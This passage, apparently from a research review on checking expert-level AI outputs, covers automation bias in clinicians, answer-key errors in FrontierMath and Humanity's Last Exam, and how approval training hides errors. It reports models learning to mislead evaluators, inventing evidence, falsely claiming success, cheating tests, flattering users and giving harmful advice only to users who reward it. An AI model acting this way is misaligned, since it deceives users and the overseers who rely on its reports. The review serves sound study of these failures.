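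Other studies asked clinicians to make a diagnosis with AI advice at hand. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a trial of doctors who had studied the technology's weaknesses. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases with optional access to GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions and scored 90%. The other group scored 76% after receiving suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors (Ashoo).

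Both groups had access to AI, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. A trial with 111 medical students helps separate these effects because it included students who saw no AI explanation. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. However, the students were novices and may have known too little to resist a bad explanation.

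*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of scans rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The radiologists could see each scan and usually read such scans correctly, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for their errors. The researchers chose the 30% share of wrong suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

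### Planted errors in a rating task

In all of these diagnostic studies, clinicians could see the AI's advice before settling on an answer. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), experts formed their own opinion first. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI system's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each, and could change their own ratings. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores had been replaced with false ones, each at least two points from the original.

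The experts caught the false scores 44% of the time, meaning that they marked disagreement with them. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Larger errors were easier to spot. The experts caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. These figures come from only 26 planted errors, all of which an expert could confirm from the video itself, so the catch rate for errors that require outside knowledge could well be lower.

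When most outputs are correct, a 10% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught errors. If 100 of 1,000 AI scores were wrong, the experts would flag 44 of the wrong scores and 90 of the 900 right ones, so about two thirds of their objections would be mistaken.

The experts had already rated the videos and usually kept their ratings, changing 21% after seeing a false score and 17% after seeing a correct one. Keeping a rating is a sensible response to a false score, so the low rate of revision is partly a good sign. It also means that the final ratings alone seldom reveal that an expert spotted an error, which is recorded in the disagreement marks.

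Seeing the AI's genuine scores reduced the experts' average error against the reference ratings from 0.87 to 0.73 points. A researcher set those ratings after reading the AI's comments, which may have made the AI seem more helpful than it was. Still, the AI flagged a real error in a biology video whose explanation all 12 experts had accepted as essentially correct. The video placed DNA replication in prophase I, an early stage of the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but DNA replicates before division begins.

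### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Black Box Warning* cites Skitka and colleagues' explanation that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information or think hard about what they have. It also mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-trace readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat.

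Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, whether or not the belief came from a machine. It implies a different remedy from the one for people who miss errors because they stop looking. Making those people look should help, but people who look mainly for supporting evidence can become more convinced of a wrong answer by looking more.

The mammogram results fit automation bias well. The readers had the skill and evidence to judge the scans, but changing the machine's suggestion changed their verdicts. The ratings alone can't show whether they examined the scans less carefully or searched them for signs that matched the suggestion. The trial with AI-trained physicians also fits, since physicians reasoned worse about the same cases when the advice was bad. The trial can't support Ashoo's claim that AI training made no difference to the bias, because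 every participant had taken the course. It can only show that training did not remove the bias.

Reduced effort cannot be the whole explanation for Study 2, because participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias and suggest that people took support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. One of their Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose the better of two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4's answer began by translating the opening words, and anyone with a dictionary could confirm that part. But both translations opened with the same words, so confirming their meaning didn't show which was better.

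Confirmation bias in Study 2 is plausible but unproven, because participants can be misled without being biased. A participant who knows only that the model is usually right should lean towards its answer, and will then be wrong whenever the model is. Participants can also find evidence in their research that would mislead even a fair reader. The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers come closest to a test, since they couldn't be biased towards them. They scored no higher than the others, but they also lacked GPT-4's help, and ten people are too few to settle the matter.

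Some missed errors can be explained without bias. The experts who accepted the biology video's mistake had not yet seen any AI scores, and one admitted not knowing enough to judge. The junior clinicians' 15.8% could also be due to ignorance, deference or both. To separate the causes, researchers would need to show similar clinicians the same false statements, attributed to someone such as a student, and compare how many each group caught.

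*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to check, so deference would be greatest for outputs that only experts can check. Having the model explain its answer does not reliably prevent this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after the model gave a biased response, and showing its chain of reasoning did not reduce the effect.

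### When reviewers catch more

Reviewers have caught more of the errors in clinical notes drafted by software. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the claim, and the least experienced left it in. That is a single error, but *For the record*, a review of speech recognition technology, reports a larger effect: human review cut clinically significant errors in the notes it produced from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

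Reading arguments for both sides may help too. In Study 1, half of the participants read arguments that the model had written for both options before they began their conversation. When the model's original answer was wrong, these participants were more accurate than the others. This finding was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not set out to test it, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy across all questions.

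The arguments also made participants trust the model less in general, although it was right three times out of four. Their probability estimates were less accurate than those of people who had simply deferred to the model. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which kind of error does more harm. Extra doubt does little harm by comparison if a false alarm only means a second look and a false approval could hurt a patient.

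Reviewers can also commit to an answer before they see the model's, as the experts did in the teaching-video study. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, who found that teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. When two answers are reached independently, agreement between them is evidence that they are right. Suppose that a reviewer and a model are each right on 75% of two-option questions and that their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 62.5% of the questions, and 90% of the answers they agree on will be right. The questions they disagree on can go to an expert. If the reviewer adopts the model's answer instead, the two agree on everything and are right 75% of the time. In practice the benefit of independent answers will be smaller, because people and models find many of the same questions hard.

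## How can training on human approval hide errors?

Raters catch some kinds of error far more often than others, so training on their approval mainly removes the errors they can see. A model can therefore become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become harder to find.

### The selection effect

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right, 30 plainly wrong and 10 subtly wrong. Raters approve 90% of the right answers and 90% of the subtly wrong ones, which look right to them, but only 10% of the plainly wrong ones. In a simplified version of training, the developers keep only the approved answers and teach the model to produce more like them. The table shows the results after one round and after a second with the same approval rates. All the numbers are invented.

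| | Right | Plainly wrong | Subtly wrong | Error rate | Subtle share of errors | Wrong answers that raters would approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| After one round | 54 | 3 | 9 | 18% | 75% | 70% |
| After two rounds | 48.6 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 15% | 96% | 87% |

The first round cuts the error rate by more than half. But subtle errors rise from a quarter of all errors to three quarters, so the same raters, with the same skill and standards, would now approve 70% of the wrong answers instead of 30%. More rounds would help very little, because raters approve right and subtly wrong answers at the same rate. There would still be six right answers for each subtly wrong one, so the error rate couldn't fall below one in seven.

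Developers train a reward model on the ratings and use its scores to adjust the language model's response probabilities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the result under ideal conditions. The trained model gives response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to π(y|x) · e^(βr(x, y)), where π(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving that response, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

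Under this formula, two responses with equal scores keep their original ratio, as the right and subtly wrong answers in the table do. If subtly wrong answers score higher than right ones by d, training multiplies the ratio of subtly wrong to right answers by e^(βd). With βd = 1, there would be about 27 subtly wrong answers for every 60 right ones, up from 10. Raters might well prefer subtly wrong answers on hard questions, where the correct answer may need qualifications or an unfamiliar method and a wrong one can be simple and confident.

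Human researchers also write for reviewers, so some of their errors survive for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in research by AI systems, because training optimises those systems more strongly for human approval.

### Do models learn to persuade?

The selection effect only requires that a model makes several kinds of error and that raters miss some of them. A stronger claim is that training on approval teaches a model to present wrong answers more convincingly. The two effects differ partly in degree, since training builds persuasive habits by rewarding those that happen to appear. But in the example above, selection came with a large gain in accuracy, whereas a model that learns to persuade could win more approval without becoming more accurate.

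In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the stronger claim with human evaluators. They trained two small open models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The first answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues had used, by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The second wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests.

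For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on this kind of answer and argument. The other was a general model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters. Raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the human verdicts themselves.

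Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the reading questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. The freelancers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. The engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

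| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely did. In the first setting, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain why false approval rose. Laziness can't explain it either, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

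The evaluators' written reasons suggest that training made the model's mistakes harder to spot. When the original model argued for a wrong answer, it sometimes contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained model argued consistently for one side and invented or selected evidence that seemed to fit, including statistics in one case. Its wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Selection against errors that evaluators notice could be enough to explain why these became rarer, but the more coherent arguments look more like learned persuasion.

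As a control, Wen and colleagues instead trained the models with rewards for an answer only if it was right, and for a program only if it passed every test. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the original rewards. On the reading questions, this training did not reward the model for better arguments, and many evaluators said they were unsure. The researchers used reinforcement learning in both cases, so the control suggests that most of the harm came from the flawed reward.

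The researchers also tried to catch the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on their own approval-trained model. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore miss errors that approval training has unintentionally made convincing.

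### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). The QuALITY passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them off at 482 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

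They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they kept the other changes but went back to cutting the passages short and hiding them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, whereas in their rerun of the original setup it had fallen as the reward rose.

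The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics would still be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off text, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long documents. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check long articles. According to the critics, the original paper did not mention cutting off text or withholding the passage.

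The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training produces an effect of this size. It does not rule out the effect, because the critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. The trained model was right 72% of the time, but they did not measure how convincing its wrong answers were. The selection effect should make those answers harder for people to reject than the untrained model's errors.

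Raters in the flawed setup couldn't check answers against the facts, and neither can raters who lack the expertise to judge an expert-only output. But a model writing a proof or a diagnosis usually has some chance of getting it right. In the reading experiment, the model usually lacked the text it needed, so it could seldom improve its score by being accurate.

### Models that have the facts

Later experiments gave the facts to the model but not to the rater. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers on products whose features only the chatbot could see. Another language model played the shopper. In the standard version, it rated the conversation before learning what it had bought. In the alternative, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution it wanted.

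The researchers then tested both chatbots in a study with 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer looking only at those would have seen little difference between a misleading chatbot and a useful one. Showing raters the outcome worked because buying a product soon reveals whether the advice was true. It would help less with a mathematical proof, whose errors may have no visible consequences for years.

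In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group examined what the chatbots claimed. When the product information showed that a requested feature was absent, an 8-billion-parameter model falsely claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before training on immediate ratings and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, positive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates suggested that the model's claims followed the facts less closely after training, although it had not become much more confused about them.

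This goes beyond the selection effect in the table, where training reduced total errors. Here the model made several times as many false claims. However, the scenario rewarded false claims unusually directly, because the researchers controlled the information about the cheapest product and a shopper is happiest to hear that it has everything they want. Language models also stood in for human raters during training.

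*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports similar behaviour in a chatbot that booked tickets. The booking software returned an error that the simulated users could not see. They tended to give bad feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether they should travel. In a separate test with therapy-style conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise those users, give them harmful advice and behave well with the rest, so a spot check of random conversations would have found little wrong.

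The researchers also tried using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. Like a human rater, an AI judge can produce a selection effect by removing the bad behaviour it detects and leaving the rest.

A model can also change the evidence a rater sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* gives the example of a model that gives the answer a user hopes for and secretly edits a file to make that answer appear true. The user rewards the answer, so training reinforces both the answer and the edit.

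### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. It is a useful test of approval training because researchers can put a false belief in a question and see which responses get a higher reward. Shapira and colleagues did this by adding remarks such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On about 30–40% of the questions, the responses that agreed with the mistake had a higher average score than those that corrected it.

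They then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the model wrote more responses, the share of sycophantic answers grew on questions where the reward favoured agreement and shrank on the others. Optimising for this reward therefore made the model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority, and an average over all the questions could hide that decline.

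Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason matters more for expert-only outputs, where a non-specialist rater may well hold the same misconception as the person asking. They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, but they have not tested this. They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. Applying it requires knowing which beliefs are false, so it helps less on questions that the developers cannot answer.

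A related problem led OpenAI to withdraw an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI had released the update despite concerns from its expert testers. The episode is stronger evidence that training on approval can distort a deployed model than that it hides errors, because gushing praise is easy to notice.

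### Overstated success

An AI agent usually ends a long task with a report on what it did. A user who reads only the report may approve work that the agent never finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims with the app databases in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Types of agent that explicitly signalled completion falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures.

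AI judges made the problem worse to the extent that they relied on the same surface signs as a hurried reader. On AppWorld, they treated long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success, and on another set of tasks, confident wording swayed them. If developers used such judges to supply the reward, training would favour agents that sounded confident or took many complicated steps.

Leading models have also overstated their success. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. They think such behaviour gets worse on harder tasks. But on AppWorld, false claims of success were more common on easier tasks, where agents said they had finished after exploring only briefly. Whether such behaviour increases with difficulty may therefore depend on the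 kind of task.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may cause the overstatement. Developers often give an agent a single reward for a whole attempt, based on its final answer or an overall judgement. If an attempt scores well, training reinforces everything in it, including a misleading report that nobody checked. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so training never taught them to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The studies of agents don't settle whether training is the cause, because they measured finished models and did not compare the same model with and without training on approval.

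### Training on automatically checked answers

Developers now do much of their training without asking people to judge the outputs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematics and code. A program compares the model's answer with a known solution, or runs its code against tests, and the result becomes the reward. With a reliable check, a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. Wen and colleagues' control was a small example of this kind of training, and it misled people far less.

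An automatic check can still produce a selection effect if it misses some errors. In Wen and colleagues' main programming experiment, the reward came from two easy automatic tests, and the trained model often wrote programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Replacing the rater with software changed little because the researchers had designed the software to miss the same errors that raters miss.

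Checking the final answer also doesn't test the reasoning. A model can reach the right answer through a mistake, and training will then reinforce the mistake. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a reward model used to find such cases among responses to questions about images. When people inspected a set of these responses, they confirmed faulty reasoning or invented details in 95.8% of them. This may not matter to a user who only needs the answer, but a proof depends on its reasoning, and a model trained only to reach correct final answers has had no direct training in writing sound arguments.

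Many other tasks have no answer that a program can check. Yang and colleagues give open-ended questions, creative writing and complex work by agents as examples. For these tasks, developers use learned reward models, written scoring guides and AI judges. These often apply criteria taken from human judgements, so they can miss the same errors that people miss. The selection effect should therefore be weakest for code with thorough tests and mathematics problems with a known answer, and strongest for work such as medical advice and research reports, where non-specialists also have the most trouble spotting the errors that remain.

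The size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown. The experiments that trained models on approval mainly used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most used simulated raters. Leading developers also combine several kinds of reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so results from training on one kind of reward may not apply to their models. The selection effect occurs whenever a reward catches some errors more reliably than others, whatever the model's size. The evidence that models learn to persuade is weaker, because it comes from a disputed experiment and from simulations in which misleading the user earned an unusually high reward.

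## Do experts agree, and are their answer keys right?

Training on automatically checked answers works only as well as the answer key. For expert-level questions, specialists write the key, and researchers usually assume it is correct. In 2025 and 2026, several groups checked such keys closely and found far more errors than the test writers had expected.

### The FrontierMath review

FrontierMath is a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that the research group Epoch AI uses to compare models. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its 350 original problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a grader compares the result with the stored answer.

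In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and had people review the whole set. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a month later Epoch had found errors in 42% of the original set, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. It removed 7 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier but only 5 of the other 300, which may mean that errors in very hard problems are harder to repair.

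Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three that Epoch had fixed in January, each of a different kind. The first was in a problem's grader, and regrading credited five versions of OpenAI's models with a correct answer. The second was in a problem statement, which Epoch corrected before rerunning the better models. The third was a misprint in a sample problem, and several models had correctly solved the problem as printed rather than the one its author intended.

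Epoch AI had looked for errors before. Mathematicians reviewed each problem before accepting it, and Epoch reported at the time that second reviews of a random sample found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. If the sample was typical of the set, those second reviewers missed most of the errors. This comparison is rough because the earlier and later reviews may have counted different things as errors.

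A smaller project shows in more detail how models help to find such faults. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions by 49 mathematicians. A language model checked each submission for mathematical typos, inconsistencies, missing content and errors in reasoning. It flagged 16 possible problems, which the organisers discussed with the contributors by email. The contributors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three.

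Later, the organisers compared the key with models' answers from testing, and question authors corrected four more answers. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. The fourth did not, so a model's disagreement with the key can be a useful warning even when the model is also wrong. Neither method is likely to find a mistake that the model shares with the question's author.

### Humanity's Last Exam

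An earlier case shows how a search for hard questions can fill a test with wrong answers. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how they collected them. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, attracted partly by prizes of up to $5,000 a question. The organisers tried each question on leading models and kept those the models got wrong. About 13,000 questions passed and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

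A question can pass such a filter because it is hard or because its key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the other 190 pass. All 50 flawed questions pass too, as long as no model happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. If models solved 95% of the sound questions, it would rise to just over half, so the questions that pass need more careful checking as models improve.

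FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, reported in 2025 that about 29% of HLE's chemistry and biology questions had answers that were incorrect or misleading according to published research. Scale AI ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then checked the whole set in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts reviewed the results. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and a final group chose between them or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still marked uncertain.

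These counts overstate the number of wrong answers. Some revised questions had faults only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and the reviewers classed questions from hard-to-verify subjects as uncertain. The gains in score give a better estimate. On average, models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on all the text questions, and 30 to 40 points on those whose statement or answer had changed. The ratio of these gains implies that roughly a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could affect the score.

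The repaired questions were also easier than average. GPT-5.2 scored 14% on them before the repairs and 52% afterwards, compared with 43% on the full corrected set. The other six models in the results table also did better on the repaired questions than on the full set. The filter would produce this difference, since a question with a wrong key can pass it without being hard. Part of the difference may also come from the audit, because models helped to find the faults and were more likely to reveal a wrong key when they knew the right answer.

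The original HLE, published in *Nature* in January 2026, and the revised version from February are both public. An HLE score therefore means little unless the version is given.

### When the model is right and the key is wrong

Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, the answer key is right on 90, and the two are never wrong on the same question. They disagree on 15 questions, and the model is right on ten of these, or two thirds. A marker who trusts the key counts all 15 against the model and reports a score of 85%.

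If the model's accuracy is *a* and the key's is *k*, the model is right in a fraction (1 − *k*) / ((1 − *a*) + (1 − *k*)) of their disagreements. The table fixes *k* at 90%.

| Model's true accuracy | Score against the key | Disagreements in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 70% | 33% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 85% | 67% |
| 99% | 89% | 91% |

When a model and the answer key disagree, the usual assumption is that the key is right. This assumption works well for a weak model, but it is wrong more often than not for a model more accurate than the key. The result changes little if the model's errors and the key's are unrelated, so that both are sometimes wrong on the same question by chance. A model with 95% accuracy would still be right in about 65% of the disagreements.

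Shared errors matter more. If the model's five mistakes all repeat mistakes in the key, it scores 95%, while a model that is always right scores 90%. The model could repeat the key's mistakes if it and the key's author had both relied on the same faulty textbook.

The Leipzig questions are a real case in which the original answer key was more accurate than the model. Stump and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 Pro failed 12 of the 100 questions in all three attempts when graded against the corrected key. Against the original key, it would also have failed the three questions whose answers the authors changed to match its own, so the model was right in about 3 of 15 disagreements.

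Errors in an answer key affect models' rankings less than their scores. If no model gives the key's wrong answers, every score falls by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Epoch AI found that all scores were higher on the corrected FrontierMath, but the rankings were similar. Zhai and colleagues' corrections raised every model's score on the full set without reversing the order of any two.

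A score near the top of the scale, however, can't show how much a model still gets wrong. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers of the corrected FrontierMath. If 5% of the answers in the corrected key were still wrong, and the model never gave the same wrong answers, those errors would account for 5 of the 13 points it lost.

Faulty answer keys also distort measures of a model's confidence. "Humanity's Last Exam" reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. On questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired, the measured gap between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28, where zero is perfect, so errors in the key caused much of the apparent overconfidence on those questions. On the full set, the gap fell only from 45 to 36, so the model was still substantially overconfident.

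Automatic marking passes the key's errors into the score. HLE used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare each answer with the key, and FrontierMath uses a program. Neither is meant to check whether the key is right, whereas a specialist reading a full solution might notice an error in the key. The errors also affect training when developers use the comparison as a reward. In the example above, two thirds of the unrewarded answers would be correct, and on questions with a wrong key, a model could earn the reward only by reproducing the mistake.

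### How far First Proof's referees agreed

A proof has no short answer to compare with a key, so First Proof depended on people to read each proof. In the informal first round, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. For the June round, they recruited the 30 referees and published the referees' reports.

The referees mostly agreed on whether a proof worked. None of the editors' summaries in Abouzaid and colleagues describes a solution that one referee would have passed and another failed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a later test of automatic proof checkers limited to solutions with a clear verdict. They dropped one system whose proofs were full of errors, then kept a solution only if every referee had found major faults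 or every referee had called it essentially flawless. This left 16 of the 39 solutions, 13 flawed and three correct.

The referees may have agreed on some of the other 23, because the rule also excluded solutions for which every referee had asked for minor revisions. The dropped system was almost certainly Momus, the weakest of the four. The editors failed exactly 13 solutions from the other three systems, so the referees seem to have been unanimous about all of those failures. They agreed less often on the top grade. The editors rated five solutions from these systems essentially flawless, but only three had that grade from every referee.

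This agreement would be more impressive if the referees had worked separately. They met in one place and could ask each other mathematical questions, though the organisers told them to make their own judgements. The people who wrote the problems had suggested the referees, and one referee had evidently written the problem under review. Experts may also agree more readily on proofs, which have clearer standards than most expert work.

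The referees disagreed more about how serious a fault was than about whether it existed. They agreed that ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 had a major gap, but debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. All three referees of ChatGPT's answer to problem 10 chose major revisions, though one considered it borderline for rejection because it did not prove the main technical result. In both cases, the referees saw the gap but were unsure how much work it would take to fill. Averaging their grades would mix this uncertainty with doubt about whether the proof was correct.

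The referees disagreed less sharply on Problem 1, where both thought ProofCouncil's proof was correct. One asked for minor revisions because parts were hard to understand. The other noticed that a summary of the strategy was misleading or even false, but called the proof essentially flawless because nothing in it depended on the summary. The organisers had limited the effect of such differences by ruling that a correct and comprehensible solution had to be rated at least "minor revisions", however badly written. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) went further and had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

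Experts can also disagree about what a question means. One HLE question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts a draft when both are the same model. The answer in the key was less than always, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, since the acceptance probability is min(1, P_target / P_draft) and the two probabilities are equal in theory. Their answer is right about the algorithm, though the original could be right when the algorithm runs on a real computer. The audit counted the original answer as wrong, but a clearer question might have prevented the dispute.

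### Correcting the keys

A defender of expert judgement can reply that experts eventually corrected most of these errors. Models flagged many of the suspected errors, but people decided which were real, and Epoch kept 338 of its 350 problems. Second referees, a final arbiter and published reports make it easier to catch one expert's mistake. The FrontierMath and HLE results are evidence against treating a single expert's answer as ground truth, but much weaker evidence against trusting an answer that several experts have tried to refute.

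That process is slow. Epoch completed the larger part of FrontierMath in February 2025 and released the corrected version in June 2026. For more than a year, it published scores that depended on faulty problems. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, so anyone tracking progress has to rerun older models or accept a break in the record.

More than a quarter of HLE questions still had no verdict after outside review, model checks and expert adjudication. Researchers can drop such questions, but the remaining test will then over-represent subjects in which experts agree easily.

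Publishing a test helps outsiders correct it but also lets models learn the answers. FutureHouse and *HLE-Verified* could audit HLE because its 2,500 questions are public. Epoch has published only 12 FrontierMath problems, so outsiders can't check the rest in the same way.

When experts recheck questions that an AI has flagged, they may defer to the model's answer unless they first solve the problem themselves, which takes longer. Checking only the questions where the model and the answer key disagree would also miss any mistake the two share. To estimate how many shared mistakes remain, experts would have to rework a random sample of the questions where the two agree.

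## Is checking an expert-level output cheaper than producing it?

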